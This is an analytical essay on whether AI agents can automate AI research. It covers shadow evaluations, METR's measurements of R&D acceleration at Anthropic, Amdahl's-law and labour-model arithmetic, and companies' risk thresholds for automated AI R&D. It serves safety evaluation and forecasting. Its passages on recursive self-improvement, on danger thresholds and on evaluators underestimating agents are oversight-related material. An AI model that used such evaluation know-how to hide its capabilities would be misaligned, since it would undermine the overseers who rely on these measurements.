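InnovationEval still gives agents a specific number to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test agents without one. They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers and asked an agent to answer each question and write its own paper. The original authors then graded the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the findings because they are unpublished, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

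The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credits for experiments. It did all the engineering without help. The authors scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

According to the logs, the agent proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Within ten hours it had given up its most ambitious aims on both questions, and it never fundamentally changed course afterwards. It asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the problems that the authors would later point out, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It finished with hours left and more than half of its model budget unspent. On an improvement-scored task, an agent in this position would see that its score was still low,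 but here it had to judge for itself that the work wasn't good enough and then think of something better to do.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on recursive self-improvement, which could have influenced the study. The agent also had days for questions that had taken the authors months. But bias alone is unlikely to explain grades this low, and when GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one question in a different harness, nearly all the same failures occurred. It would be more informative to know how a capable outside researcher would do in six days.

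In November 2026, METR added tasks that require judgement to its suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks models can complete is still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America summarises the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

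The evaluation-design result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals the same researchers find useful, which may not be high either. The result is still directly relevant, because designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure and how, and the designers of an improvement-scored task have already made those decisions for the agent.

### How much of research is optimisation

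A natural reply is that AI research is mostly about improving defined measures. Companies want lower training loss, faster kernels and cheaper answers, and people can keep choosing the questions while agents do the rest. Kirgis and colleagues themselves list demonstrations in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that agents have brought rapid progress in efficiency and speed, and expect more wherever success is easy to verify.

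They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, because of Amdahl's law. If agents make a share p of the work s times as fast and leave the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If agents speed up half of all research work by a factor of 100, research as a whole goes only 1.98 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If they speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, the whole goes about 9 times as fast. The share of the work that agents can speed up therefore matters far more than how well they score on that share.

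METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure the overall effect there (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

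By Amdahl's law, a doubling is possible even if agents do nothing for half of the work. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has two steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. Suppose algorithms normally contribute 60% of progress and computing 40%. If computing grows at its old rate, total progress can double only if the contribution from algorithms rises from 0.6 to 1.6, or by a factor of 2.7.
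2. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2.7 requires about seven times as much labour.

Cotra estimates the initial figure at 4 to 9. She thinks it may now be about 10, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

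If researchers work ten times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that AI speeds up at least 90% of what they do. That is hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic uses stronger models internally, and that its researchers supply the judgement themselves and give the models pieces of work with a clear measure of success. The estimate may also be too high. The calculation squares an uncertain number, so if algorithms had to progress only 1.5 times as fast, labour would have to increase 2.25-fold instead of sevenfold.

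Public evidence is mixed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR research note from August 2026, compared rates of published discoveries. It found that researchers were finding security flaws much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but new optimisations not dramatically faster. This is surprising if agents that score well on optimisation benchmarks are already transforming the field, although companies may not be publishing their best optimisations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

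### Danger thresholds

Developers have used improvement-scored tasks mainly for reassurance. An agent that does badly at improving training code when given a clear objective, a working starting point and fast feedback probably can't replace the people who do this work without those aids. Google DeepMind reasoned this way when it compared Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench results with its alert level. A low score supports this conclusion only if the evaluators got the best out of the agent, and the effect of one new prompt on Opus 4.7 shows how much they could underestimate it. Once agents pass, the argument no longer works, but a high score doesn't establish that they are dangerous.

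A commentator quoted in *wunan's shortform* said that one of Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, described all of the company's AI research evaluations as close to saturation. The card also included a staff survey in which the median heavy user reported being twice as productive with AI, though the commentator suspected that the staff were overestimating.

Anthropic also used a survey as evidence in its February 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among the non-public evidence, alongside internal research evaluations and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative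 one. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it fully. METR recommended evidence that would give earlier warning.

Anthropic's policy from July 2026 ties the threshold to the pace of progress instead of a test score. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic will treat the threshold as met when:

- it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research
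- AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

Observed progress in AI ability measures what evaluators care about more directly than a kernel benchmark can, and it doesn't require assuming that skill on the benchmark transfers to other work. But there is no known scale on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in ability, so whether progress counts as "twice as fast" depends on how the analyst combines benchmarks. A company also needs months of results to see a change in the trend, and by then its researchers have been using the faster models for months.

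The new threshold was soon hard to apply. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR used figures in the private version of the same Anthropic report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Because that estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, it can't show whether the speedup had reached 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks the company already had.

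OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on its internal Recursive Self-Improvement benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI also said that Sol had helped train Luna, a smaller model, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Sol's work on Luna is closer to evidence of faster research than the benchmark score is. Kirgis and colleagues note that the model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this work.

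Improvement-scored tasks could still help with thresholds if people attempted them with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. This method avoids asking people how productive they feel, and it measures the speedup in researchers' time, which Cotra's model can use. If Fable 5 sped up all research labour by 1.8 compared with Opus 4.6, progress on algorithms would be √1.8, or 1.34, times as fast. With algorithms contributing 60% of progress, total progress would be 0.6 × 1.34 + 0.4, or about 1.2, times as fast. Most research labour doesn't involve reducing a runtime,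 so the true figure could be much lower.
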